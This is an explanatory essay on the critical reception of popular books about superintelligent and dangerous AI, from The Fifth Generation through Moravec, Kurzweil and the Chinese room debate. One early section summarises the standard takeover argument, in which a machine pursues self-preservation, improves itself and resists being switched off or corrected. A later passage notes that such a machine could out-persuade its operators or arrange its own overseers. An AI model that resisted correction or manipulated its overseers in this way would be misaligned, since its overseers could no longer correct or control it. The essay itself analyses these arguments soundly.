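# How reviewers and journalists have received arguments for transformative and dangerous AI since the 1980s

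## What claims were reviewers judging, and how is their reception studied?

Since the early 1980s, engineers, philosophers and journalists have written popular books about machines that will equal and then exceed human intelligence. Some authors welcomed the prospect, and others wrote to prevent it. Critics and reporters responded in newspapers, magazines and academic journals, and scholars call these published responses the books' reception.

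In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog (2012) traced the ideas in these books back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine before machines became our masters. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later authors relied on, in which a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" of improvement. From 1983 onwards, books making such claims reached ordinary bookshops, and literary editors had to find reviewers for them.

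### Four claims

Arguments for transformative and dangerous AI combine four claims, with varying emphasis, and each claim needs its own evidence. The first is that machines will reach human ability. A critic can contest it by arguing that computers will never do some particular thing that people do. The second is that machines will then quickly surpass us. This depends on Good's loop of self-improvement or something like it, and a critic who accepts the loop may still think that shortages of chips or data would slow it down.

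Another claim is that AI will transform society. Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and it could do so while remaining worse than people at many tasks. The last claim is that AI may kill or displace humans.

A reader can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts parity, speed and transformation, but expects people to merge happily with the machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec also accepted the danger, but still wanted to go ahead with building them. He wrote in 1988, in passages that lukeprog quotes, that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that we have "very little choice", because only a fast-growing culture can survive the viruses and asteroids that will come sooner or later.

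Four terms recur throughout this history. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The singularity is a predicted period in which self-improving machines make change too fast to foresee. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under an unending tyranny. Many writers on AI use the term for extinction alone, which causes confusion in reviews because a critic who doubts that machines would kill everyone has not answered an author who expects them to displace people without killing them all.

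How would a machine that nobody built as a weapon come to threaten anyone? Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument in five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then tried to eat.
2. Whatever final goal a machine has, certain intermediate goals will serve it, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged.
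3. A machine that can improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly, and leave people behind in a short time.
4. When its makers notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off or correct it, it will resist, since a machine that is off achieves nothing.
5. If it is by then far better than people at planning and persuasion, they will probably not regain control.

This argument depends on each of its five steps, or a substitute for each, and a critic can dispute any of them. It does not require the machine to feel anything.

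### The books

The table below lists the main books, with a dash for those whose case does not rest on a date. The two newest books are *Obsolete*, an attack on the AI companies by the journalist Lovely, and *The AGI Chronicles*, Kevin Roose's history of those companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. According to the summary line of *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?* (Bacharach, 2026), a review of Roose's book in The New Republic, Roose expects machines to surpass us soon.

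| Year | Book | Author | Central claim | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *The Fifth Generation* | Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck | Machines that reason with expert knowledge will be a main source of national wealth, and Japan may build them first | Early 1990s, the end of Japan's ten-year project |
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* | K. Eric Drexler | Molecular machines, with AI to speed up their design, could bring abundance or destroy life | – |
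| 1988 | *Mind Children* | Hans Moravec | Robots will match people and then succeed them as their heirs | Computers as powerful as a brain: supercomputers by 2010, personal computers by 2030 |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Ray Kurzweil | Machines will equal human intelligence and people will merge with them | 2029 |
| 1999 | *Robot* | Hans Moravec | Successive generations of robots will reach human reasoning and take over the economy | About 2040 |
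| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | Ray Kurzweil | Exponential progress in computing leads to a singularity | 2029 for human level, 2045 for the singularity |
| 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat | The race to build superintelligence may well end the human era | – |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | A superintelligence with badly chosen goals could end humanity, so people must solve the control problem first | A sizeable chance of human-level machines by mid-century |
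| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | – |
| 2026 | *Obsolete* | Garrison Lovely | AI companies are racing to replace people, and the public can stop them | – |
| 2026 | *The AGI Chronicles* | Kevin Roose | A few rival companies are racing to build superintelligence, and machines will soon surpass us | Soon |

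In October 2026, *Smarter Than Us*, by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton with Patchen Barss and published by Penguin Random House, was still available only for pre-order.

The enthusiasts Kurzweil and Moravec committed to specific years, but the writers who warned about AI mostly did not, and Bostrom gave only a hedged range. Critics who complain of missed deadlines therefore have a better case against the enthusiasts.

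### Who gives the verdict

The reception consists of four kinds of article with different purposes. A news report records an event, such as a book's publication or a well-known scientist's resignation. A profile describes a person, so it rightly covers the subject's upbringing and manner. An opinion column gives the columnist's own views, prompted by the book. Only a book reviewer has a duty to report what an author argued and to judge it. Remarks about an author's eccentricity are therefore normal in a profile but a flaw in a review, unless the reviewer has also dealt with the argument.

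The sociologist Phillipa Chong interviewed 40 critics about how book reviews are produced. In *Author Interview* (2020), she explained that editors choose books less for their quality than for the buzz around an author and whether a suitable critic comes to mind. Most of the critics preferred to mute their criticism, partly because a reviewer may later have their own book reviewed. In *Why Book Reviewing Isn't Going Anywhere*, Chong suggested to Nover that people with a career outside writing, such as university teachers, feel freer to be harsh.

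All 40 reviewers wrote about fiction, so the findings apply only in part to books about AI. Reviewers of AI books may even face the opposite pressure. A philosopher who harshly reviews a roboticist's book has little to fear, since the roboticist will not judge the philosopher's work for a prize.

The choice of reviewer probably matters more for these books than for novels, because no single profession is the authority on the subject. Philosophers tend to ask what thinking is, and physicists ask what is physically possible and whether a rising trend can continue. Novelists ask about the prose and what sort of person wants this future, while technology reporters compare the forecast with what companies are selling. The New York Review of Books gave *Mind Children* to the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to the philosopher John Searle. Both had already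 published well-known arguments against thinking machines, so the editors could roughly predict what they would write.

An outlet's connection to an author can also affect its reviews. *What Makes a Critic Tick?*, an economic study of book reviews, found that a media outlet was 25% more likely than others to review a book by one of its own writers, and that its ratings of those books were roughly 5% higher. Several authors in this field are journalists. Roose was a technology columnist at The New York Times and now contributes to The Atlantic, so a reader might allow for this effect when either outlet reviews his work.

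Editors also shape a verdict by choosing which books to review together. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* treated new books by Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld as three versions of one theme. Killheffer (1999) reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec in a science fiction magazine, alongside a collection by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. A later joint review from Air University Press, the US Air Force's publisher, grouped Kurzweil, an optimist, with Barrat and Bostrom, who think that kind of optimism could be fatal.

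### Objections and dismissals

Four questions help in reading any of these reviews.

1. Does the reviewer state the claim correctly?
2. Does the reviewer name the premise that he or she rejects?
3. Does the reviewer give evidence?
4. Does the reviewer argue from the author's character, the book's genre or somebody's motive?

Many arguments go wrong by misstating the claim under discussion. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, make a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". A reviewer who reports them as predicting that AI will soon kill everyone has dropped the condition and added a timeframe. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treated Bostrom's case more carefully, dividing it into four parts that start with whether machine intelligence is feasible. Kraus (2025) drew attention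 to the disputed premises in the headline, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Here is an invented review of an invented book, whose author, Vale, makes the five-step argument above:

> Like every street-corner prophet, Vale is certain that the end is near, and that our computers will one day wake up and want us dead. Mine cannot find the printer.

The reviewer misstates Vale's claim, which doesn't involve computers waking up or wanting people dead. The joke about the printer relies on an unstated premise that machines are nowhere near human ability. The only evidence for this is how one home computer behaved on one day. That is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns what machines can do, but it hardly bears on what they will do later. The comparison to a street-corner prophet is an argument from character, and its strength doesn't depend on the subject of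 Vale's book.

A fairer version might read, "Vale assumes that present methods will produce systems that can make long plans against their operators. The systems in her own examples lose track of their plans after a few steps, and she gives no reason to expect better." This criticism may soon prove wrong, but it is an objection because Vale can answer it and readers know what kind of evidence would settle it. A dismissal sets a claim aside for a reason that has no bearing on whether it is true. One review often contains both, so the labels apply to individual arguments rather than to reviewers.

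Swoboda and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to real arguments from the press, including one that appeals to checkpoints. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. Written out in full, the argument is that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several points (somebody must build it, people must give it control of resources or weapons, the off switch must fail) and that people could step in at each. The reply is that the later checkpoints would work only against a fairly limited superintelligence, since one that could out-plan and out-persuade its operators could get round them. Good made the same reply in 1970, noting that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators. One can still side with Schmidt, but the disagreement is now specifically about whether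 people would keep control of the off switch.

Swoboda and colleagues apply the same exercise to a second popular argument. Some critics hold that the real problem is human carelessness and malice, so there is little need to study machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues accept much of that premise but find that it gives no good reason not to study both dangers.

Bacharach questions the motives of "avaricious executives who are by turns messianic and apocalyptic". If an executive describes an unreleased system that nobody outside the company can examine, the public has only the executive's word, and greed is a fair reason to discount it. When an author prints the whole argument, readers can check it, so the author's interests matter much less. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful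 AI systems. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that any of the five steps is false.

Defenders of AI risk also break the rule. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) usefully separate denying the danger from doubting its size. They then sort the doubters' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes from the start that those arguments are wrong. In their introduction they promise to reveal the critics' motivations, but they later decline to judge whether any sceptic has a hidden one.

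Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are sceptics, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for *AI going rogue?* and found many bold claims with little support. Several of the papers define the dangerous machine as conscious. So a reviewer who attacks machine consciousness may be addressing a claim that one author made and another did not.

### What survives, and what doesn't

Much of the easily available evidence about reception comes from people promoting the books. The website for Lovely's book quotes the trade magazine Publishers Weekly in three fragments joined by ellipses. The omitted text may have been more praise or a reservation, and checking requires the original review. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, posted endorsements of *Superintelligence*, including one from the astronomer Martin Rees addressed to anyone inclined to dismiss an AI takeover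 as science fiction. His endorsement is good evidence that Bostrom's supporters expected that reaction, but it doesn't show how common the reaction was.

Authors also keep reviews of their own work. A copy of Killheffer's 1999 review is on the website of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute, where Moravec worked. Such collections are useful to historians, but authors may leave out bad reviews.

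The record is also mostly American and British. In the worldwide sample of AI news used in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), 43% of the articles came from the United States and 11% from the United Kingdom. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East between 2022 and 2024, using language models to extract the moral of each story. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American articles. But North American news was gloomier in general, and the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for that. A worried tone in American papers is therefore weak evidence that their reporters have learned something worrying about AI.

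Readers elsewhere may be similar. The Japanese publisher Kodansha promotes a book on AGI to people who think human extinction through AI is absurd, which suggests its editors expect the same disbelief.

Reviewers and journalists can be too credulous as well as too dismissive. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, report that most earlier studies found coverage of AI favourable overall. They also cite research on three decades of American and British media in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes a study of six British outlets in which industry led the debate and journalists tended to overrate the technology and neglect its risks. A reporter who copies a company's forecast into a headline does no better on the four questions than the critic with the printer,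 because neither has looked for the premise. The reporter's mistake may be harder to spot because nobody in the story objects.

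## How did reviewers receive the first popular books on machine successors in the 1980s?

Reviewers read the first of these books, *The Fifth Generation* (1983), as a warning about Japan. In it, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck described a ten-year project by the Japanese government and electronics firms to build computers that could reason. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular machines, and in *Mind Children* (1988) Hans Moravec said outright that machines would replace people. Many reviewers enjoyed these books and a few were appalled, but hardly any treated the replacement of people by machines as a danger to be prevented.

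### *The Fifth Generation*

Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that a program becomes useful when it holds a great deal of knowledge about its field. A program that diagnoses illness, for example, needs facts about diseases and their symptoms, along with rules for good guessing. The Japanese planned to run such programs on hardware that carried out many steps at once. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), who reviewed the book in The New York Times, reported that this hardware was promised to raise speeds from at most 100,000 logical inferences a second to at least 100 million. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected knowledge to then matter as much to a nation's wealth as land and labour once had, and warned that America would become an agrarian country if it stood aside. They wanted a national centre for knowledge technology.

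Lehmann-Haupt wrote that the book was worth reading "whether the apocalypse it foresees is real or not." The apocalypse was the loss of an industry to Japan. He stated the claim correctly and gave one reason for calm, that the Pentagon and several industry groups had perhaps already responded, but he didn't try to settle whether the forecast was right. He ended with a passage he particularly liked, about a "geriatric robot" that bathes old people, wheels them into the sun and never tires of their stories. The home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) took the book more earnestly, as "a call to arms".

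The same robot horrified Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up stranded in a museum, living on other people's charity. Weizenbaum opened his review with a quiz that quoted this warning with the reference to the computer blanked out. He remarked that with "national socialism" in the gap, it could pass for a speech by Goebbels at the Berlin book burning of 1933. The comparison dismisses the warning without rebutting it, because almost any warning about being left behind, even a true one, could be made to sound the same way.

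The rest of Weizenbaum's review is much better. He recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had written in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and would match the whole range of the human mind in the "visible future". Twenty-five years later he still found that ambition absurd. This is an early use of the track-record objection, the argument that AI forecasts deserve little trust because earlier ones failed. He also predicted, correctly, that the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware in the coming decade but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

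Weizenbaum's moral objections didn't depend on how clever the machines became. He argued that a robot that tells old people it enjoys their stories is lying to them and relieves their children of the duty to listen. If patients prefer a computer terminal to a doctor, he thought, somebody should ask what is wrong with the doctors. He warned that a newspaper that learns what makes its reader angry could just as easily supply the police with names. Tohru Moto-oka, the titular head of the Japanese project, had promised that the new computers would eliminate "distortions in values", and Weizenbaum pointed out that totalitarian societies already do this by very unpleasant methods. He feared that people would give up the right to choose their own values for convenience, and he asked who would provide for workers whose jobs the machines had taken.

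Weizenbaum's political objection was to the military use of computer research. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that America had compelling reasons besides defence for a computing programme on the scale of the moon landings, but Weizenbaum found no such reasons in the forty pages that followed. The Pentagon's research agency had by then spent about $500 million on computer research, and he urged students at MIT and Stanford to face the likelihood that their work would end up serving the military.

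Weizenbaum did well on the first two of the four questions for reading a review. He quoted the book at length, and he named the premise he rejected, that people can put all human knowledge into exact words. His evidence was uneven. The book says that the mathematician John von Neumann's last published work was a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such work and asked for the reference, which is a strong criticism but easy to answer if the reference exists. He was less convincing when he denied that computers produce information. He argued that a machine loses information when it adds 2 and 5, because nobody can recover the 2 and the 5 from the 7. That is correct, but a chemist who gets the right molecule from a program has still learned something. He also mocked Feigenbaum's self-promotion at some length, which has no bearing on Japanese computers.

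In December Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered with a mocking open letter. They called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing", proposed that he try his substitution game with "reading and writing", and said that the geriatric robot was an obvious joke. They gave no reference for von Neumann. Weizenbaum replied that engineers could and would build even the machines that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had invented as a joke, and that the robot fitted the world described in the rest of their book. The joke can't have been very obvious, since Lehmann-Haupt had listed the robot among the book's future applications without suggesting it was satire.

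John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote the most useful assessment, in which he challenged a premise with evidence. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), drafted for the magazine *Reason*, he called the project's parallel hardware a straightforward engineering task. The larger goal required machines with common sense, which he thought depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

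McCarthy also thought the publicity came in cycles, with editors wanting stories about AI roughly every seven years and then suddenly tiring of them. In his view, Western journalists had grown bored with the energy crisis and wanted a new alarm, so they wrote about computing as a battle that only one country could survive. In his notes for the piece, he added that journalists hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death. He was talking about trade with Japan, but later critics made much the same complaint about warnings of extinction.

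### *Engines of Creation*

Drexler, a research affiliate at MIT's space laboratory, proposed building molecule-sized machines called assemblers, which would place atoms one at a time and could make nearly anything, including copies of themselves. He expected AI to automate the design of the products, and the book has a chapter on thinking machines. In a passage that Frauenfelder (1998) chose as a sample, Drexler asked what we will do when AI systems think faster than we do. He expected great abundance and very long lives if things went well, but also discussed accidents, tyranny and the end of life on Earth.

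Terence Monmaney reviewed Drexler's book for The New York Times. In the passage that Nanotechnology Now's *Engines of Creation* reprints, he quoted Drexler's forecast that the technology would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years" and answered, "That would be nice, but it is unlikely." He reasoned that computers had spread quickly and astronauts had reached the moon, yet no utopia had followed. This is a fair objection to a promise of utopia, but it doesn't rebut the forecast, because both of his examples are technologies that did arrive, and the dangers Drexler described would arrive with the machines whether or not anyone became happier.

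Kirkus Reviews (1986), which supplies short advance reviews to booksellers and librarians, ran an anonymous review that was more careful despite its breezy tone. The reviewer found plenty of science fiction and "cockeyed optimism", but reported that Drexler had considered totalitarian uses and had asked for safeguards in case the technology took over. The reviewer concluded that some of the book was no doubt preposterous and some of it might not be. The review is only a paragraph long and gives no evidence either way. A. J. Read, in the library journal Choice, thought the case plausible and mentioned the possibility that misuse would annihilate life first. Read complained most firmly that nothing in the text told readers when to consult the notes.

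In his Reason review, *From Alchemy to Androids*, the science fiction writer G. Harry Stine called the book seminal and accepted that people would misuse the technology to gain power over others. But he thought government control was the biggest danger to its development, and he urged believers in private enterprise to read the book so that they could head off the "collectivists". A joke about artificial people was about as close as he came to discussing machines that might displace us: "Why create our own competition? We've got plenty of that among ourselves already!"

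A reviewer for Foresight International read the same book as an agenda for regulating a technology well before it exists. Drexler had written about both the promise and the danger, and each reviewer could find support for what he already thought about government.

### Was Scientific American fair to Drexler?

The argument over Drexler turned hostile ten years after the book came out. *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a six-page article published in Scientific American that April, covered the field and a conference held by Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute. The summary under the headline called the enthusiasts "nanoists" and their forecast a "prophecy" that researchers working at the same scale disputed. According to letters collected in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, Stix compared Drexler to the cartoon character Mr. Peabody and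 people at the conference to acolytes. He ended with the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of cargo cult science, which is work that imitates the outward forms of science but lacks the substance.

Foresight put a full rebuttal by the researcher Ralph Merkle on the web in March. According to the Foresight Institute's own chronology, the magazine demanded in April that Foresight stop quoting the article online and comment through a letter to the editor instead. Foresight refused, arguing that the quotations were fair use. The editor-in-chief, John Rennie, defended the article in May, and Drexler and Merkle each replied that Rennie had offered no technical argument. Later that month the magazine published a web page with links to nanotechnology research, which Foresight described as amounting to a correction. That description favors Foresight, because in August the editors printed four letters,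 three of them critical, and still stood by the article.

The best letter came from Feynman's son Carl, a computer scientist. He pointed out that his father had himself proposed manipulating single atoms, had seen no physical law against it, and had offered cash prizes for progress. He wrote that calling the work a cargo cult because nobody had yet built the devices was like calling astronautics a cargo cult before Sputnik. Carl Feynman was not neutral, since he had helped set the conditions for a Foresight prize named after his father, but his claims about his father's views can be checked against what his father said. Two of the other letter writers, Marc Arnold and Jim Von Ehr, had put money into a prize in Feynman's name.

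Remarks about Drexler's manner and admirers would be normal in a profile, but Stix also judged whether the technology would work, and that judgment needed an argument. He had some material for one. He cited the critic David Jones, who had raised technical problems in the journal Nature, and reported that many of the scientists who actually moved atoms around discounted Drexler's theories. Their doubts are relevant evidence because they knew how difficult the work was. The article's references to a cartoon character and to acolytes add nothing to that evidence. In August the editors answered that readers of Foresight's critique would "find little in the way of specific cited errors". But most of the letter writers had complained that the article ridiculed people and contained very little science, which could be true even if every detail was accurate.

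The ridicule doesn't seem to have done Drexler's field much lasting harm. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described a Foresight conference with a Nobel laureate as its keynote speaker, although it also called Drexler a prophet and raised the possibility that the science would leave him behind. In 2001 Scientific American printed Drexler's article *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*. The chemist Richard Smalley still argued in C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003) that assemblers were impossible, and he worried that talk of danger would make nanotechnology lose public support. Yet according to Engineering & Science (2005), Smalley acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had led him to take an active interest in the subject.

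### *Mind Children*

Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He predicted that robots would match people within about fifty years, take over the Earth and then spread through space while humans faded away. He thought some people could join them by having a robot surgeon replace their brains, layer by layer, with a computer model. The Kirkus Reviews (1988) reviewer got the book's main claim wrong, assuring booksellers that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec preferred symbiosis. The reviewer also found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in the book.

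Perrin (1988), *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, gave Washington Post readers a better guide to Moravec's book. Noel Perrin, who taught at Dartmouth, set out Moravec's position in five steps, including the claims that only sentimental fools would resist and that resistance would fail anyway. He also guessed that the book was the most lurid Harvard University Press had ever published. Ten years later, a writer in Lingua Franca repeated this guess as a flat verdict, which misrepresents the review. Perrin expected readers to take Moravec for a mad scientist and wanted to persuade them otherwise.

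Perrin reviewed Moravec's book alongside the journalist Frederik Schodt's account of robots already at work in Japan. One Japanese factory ran unmanned at night. A construction firm had a robot that did the work of three plasterers, and more accurately. Chip makers were replacing people because people shed hair and skin. Perrin added a figure from Moravec, that computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while human beings had stayed the same. This evidence supports the early steps of Moravec's forecast much better than the later ones, and Perrin admitted that it was a far cry from plastering to ruling the universe. He thought robots would probably affect the future more than politics, sociology and environmentalism combined, but he did not suggest that anyone do anything about it.

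M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the journal Science, reviewed Moravec's book in The New York Times on 1 January 1989. In *The Souls of the New Machines* he asked whether Moravec's future was possible and whether it was desirable. He thought Moravec was at his best on the first question, particularly in explaining why walking and seeing are harder for a robot than chess. His one reservation was that Moravec assumed advanced robots would be conscious and hardly defended the assumption. Waldrop himself believed that thought is a form of information processing, so he was one of the few reviewers in this history to criticise a gap in an argument while accepting its conclusion. The gap matters much less for whether robots will push us aside than for whether we should call them our heirs.

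Waldrop thought Moravec faltered on whether the future was desirable. Moravec never doubted that people would do whatever they could. He said very little about jobs or what would become of people's sense of purpose and dignity, and he mentioned war only in passing, although the military had always been a major force behind robotics. Waldrop warned that the first near-human machines might well be soldiers and fighter planes. His review is the best of the group on all four questions and comes closest to treating displacement as a danger, though he asked only for a better discussion of it.

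A week later The New Yorker published *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a long essay by the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser. He noticed that Moravec first calls a robot's danger signals "pain", in quotation marks, but soon drops the marks and writes as if the robot hurt. Leithauser objected that this skips the question of whether any human activity is permanently closed to machines. He offered no evidence that any is, and conceded that most experts would probably side with Moravec. He thought that if minds could be copied at all, the rest of the forecast was close to inevitable.

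Leithauser was perhaps too generous to Moravec. He was so impressed by Moravec's sober pages on how badly robots move that he felt obliged to respect even the most outlandish later predictions, which include a simulator, made from a neutron star, that could bring back the dead. Moravec's careful account of robot movement in 1988 is little reason to trust a prediction like that.

Leithauser's own worry was about what people would lose. He suggested that a person who can't die may no longer be a human being, so we would become extinct on the day we became immortal. Hamlet, in his view, would mean little to an audience with no reason to fear death. He left this as something to ponder, but it is a serious thought about displacement, and his is the only one of these reviews that treats the happy version of Moravec's future as a kind of extinction.

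McCarthy had seen the manuscript two years earlier, as a paid adviser to Harvard University Press. In his report, in a file dated 31 December 1986 and titled *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, he recommended publication because the book had many ideas that readers would find interesting. He expected most of them, like him, to find some ideas convincing and others not. He thought Moravec's plans for extremely small computers involved "wishful thinking" and that the book should be franker about it. He found the projections of computer power dull, though not inaccurate. He also corrected errors in the mathematics. For instance, Moravec had written that the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with the cube of their size, but a known shortcut makes it grow more slowly. McCarthy added that the mistakes were not essential to Moravec's main points but would irritate people.

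In his report, McCarthy separated the sound parts of Moravec's book from the hopeful parts without calling him a crank. As the press's adviser, he vouched only that the ideas were interesting, though a reader who saw Harvard's name on the cover might have assumed a stronger endorsement. He didn't ask whether the future Moravec wanted would be good for people.

### Entertainment and danger

The publicity for these books makes their reception look more favorable than it was. The bookseller Fishpond prints a line from the Guardian that calls *Mind Children* an "intellectual party", along with Waldrop's praise for its survey of robotics, but omits his doubts. Moravec's own page, *Book Reviews of Mind Children*, lists the three newspaper and magazine reviews above but leaves out Penrose's review in The New York Review of Books, in which Penrose wrote that he found the brain surgery "horrific".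 Moravec later recalled "many nice reviews" and "an angry few", as quoted by Easton (1999) in *The Reference Library*.

Even so, reviewers often enjoyed these books, and some still took the arguments seriously. Perrin plainly had fun with Moravec's book, then looked for evidence. Waldrop called the robots fun and "mind-expanding", but said that Moravec owed readers answers because he wanted them to believe in the robots. Lehmann-Haupt was more clearly reading for entertainment, since he recommended *The Fifth Generation* whether or not its forecast was true.

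Several reviewers called for action on other dangers, but none proposed slowing or preventing the building of machines that would succeed us. Weizenbaum wanted a public debate and wanted students to think about whom they would be working for. He did not believe that machines would ever equal people, so he feared instead that people would hand their lives over to machines that understood nothing. Stine wanted to keep governments away from nanotechnology, and the editors of COMPUTE! wanted Americans to keep up with Japan.

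The authors are partly responsible for that. Moravec welcomed the succession, thought nobody could stop it and expected it in fifty years, so a reviewer who reported his views accurately had no programme to endorse or reject. Drexler, however, asked society to prepare. Kurt Baumgartner, a chemical company employee who reviewed him for Library Journal, fully expected nanotechnology to become a reality, but complained that Drexler kept straying from it into politics and defence.

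## Why did critics answer forecasts about machine power with arguments about consciousness?

Moravec left Roger Penrose's review off his own list. The review, in The New York Review of Books of 1 February 1990, began with the human mind. Penrose wrote that how computers transform society would depend on whether human thought is nothing more than a computation. He expected computers to become our masters if it is, and to remain subservient if it isn't.

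Other prominent reviewers answered forecasts of machine power with the consciousness objection, the argument that machines cannot surpass us because they do not understand or feel. Moravec and Kurzweil had invited this objection by making claims about the mind in their books. Moravec promised that a robot surgeon could move a reader's mind into a computer. Kurzweil called his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and by "spiritual" he meant conscious.

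The objection probably also appealed to readers. Six weeks after Penrose's review, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Penrose's own book, *The Emperor's New Mind*, in The New York Review of Books. He guessed that readers who didn't understand the book would like it best, because most people would be pleased to hear from an eminent scientist that they are not digital computers. That may help explain the objection's popularity, but it doesn't show whether the objection is right.

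### Three positions on minds and computers

Penrose complained, fairly, that Moravec never told readers how controversial his view of the mind was. Penrose set out three positions that a reasonable person might hold.

| Position | Could a computer do everything a brain does? | Would it be conscious? | What Penrose expected to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, which Moravec assumed | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines surpass us |
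| John Searle's view | Yes, in principle | No, not through computing alone | Unconscious machines could take over |
| Penrose's own view | No | No | People go on supplying the guidance and motivation |

Only Penrose's own view implies that machines won't overtake people. Penrose wrote that if Searle is right, computers might outdo us within the forty years Moravec forecast, and consciousness on Earth "will have surrendered to being ruled by insentient robots". So Penrose saw in 1990, as several later critics did not, that a machine could lack consciousness and still take over.

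### The Chinese room

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, first published his best-known argument, the Chinese room, in 1980. He repeated it in 1999 when he reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books.

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a book of rules. The book is a computer program.
2. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes other symbols back.
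3. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand any Chinese, because the rules tell him what to do with the symbols and never what they mean.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks.
6. Running a program is therefore not enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

Philosophers call the rules for arranging symbols syntax, and the meaning of the symbols semantics. Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for semantics.

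This conclusion is narrower than many readers supposed. Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that anything else that causes it must have equivalent powers. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that somebody might make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and denied only that the right program would be enough to make a machine think.

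The usual reply is that Searle looked for the understanding in the wrong place. In a review of Penrose's book for the American Mathematical Society, McCarthy (1989) compared the man in Searle's room to computer hardware. The program the man carries out would essentially have to know Chinese, even though he needn't. If he memorised the rules, his body would house two personalities, much as one computer can run several programs with different abilities. Kurzweil made the same point in his letter to the Review: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Moravec estimated that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work, and billions of scratch notes, to produce one second of intelligent conversation, and he thought the understanding would be in those notes.

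Searle told Kurzweil that if the man in the Chinese room has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, then neither does the whole room. This only restates his position, because the two sides disagree about whether a whole can understand something that its parts don't. Searle's critics haven't shown that the room understands anything, either.

Forecasts of machine power don't depend on who is right, because Searle already grants in step 3 that the room answers as well as a native speaker, which is all a forecaster needs. McCarthy (1990) noted in a draft for the magazine *Reason* that the Chinese room argument doesn't purport to limit what programs can do, only whether what they do counts as intelligence.

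### The missing premise

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the new books by Kurzweil, Moravec and Gershenfeld in The New York Times on 3 January 1999. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, Moravec (1999) protested that McGinn had called the Chinese room a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. According to Tech Monitor, McGinn also faulted all three authors for relying too much on the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its conversation from a person's. He considered the test a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that a mind is nothing more than behaviour.

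McGinn's criticism is a sound objection to treating the test as proof that a machine is conscious. It doesn't weaken the forecast that machines will outperform people, because that forecast is about behaviour.

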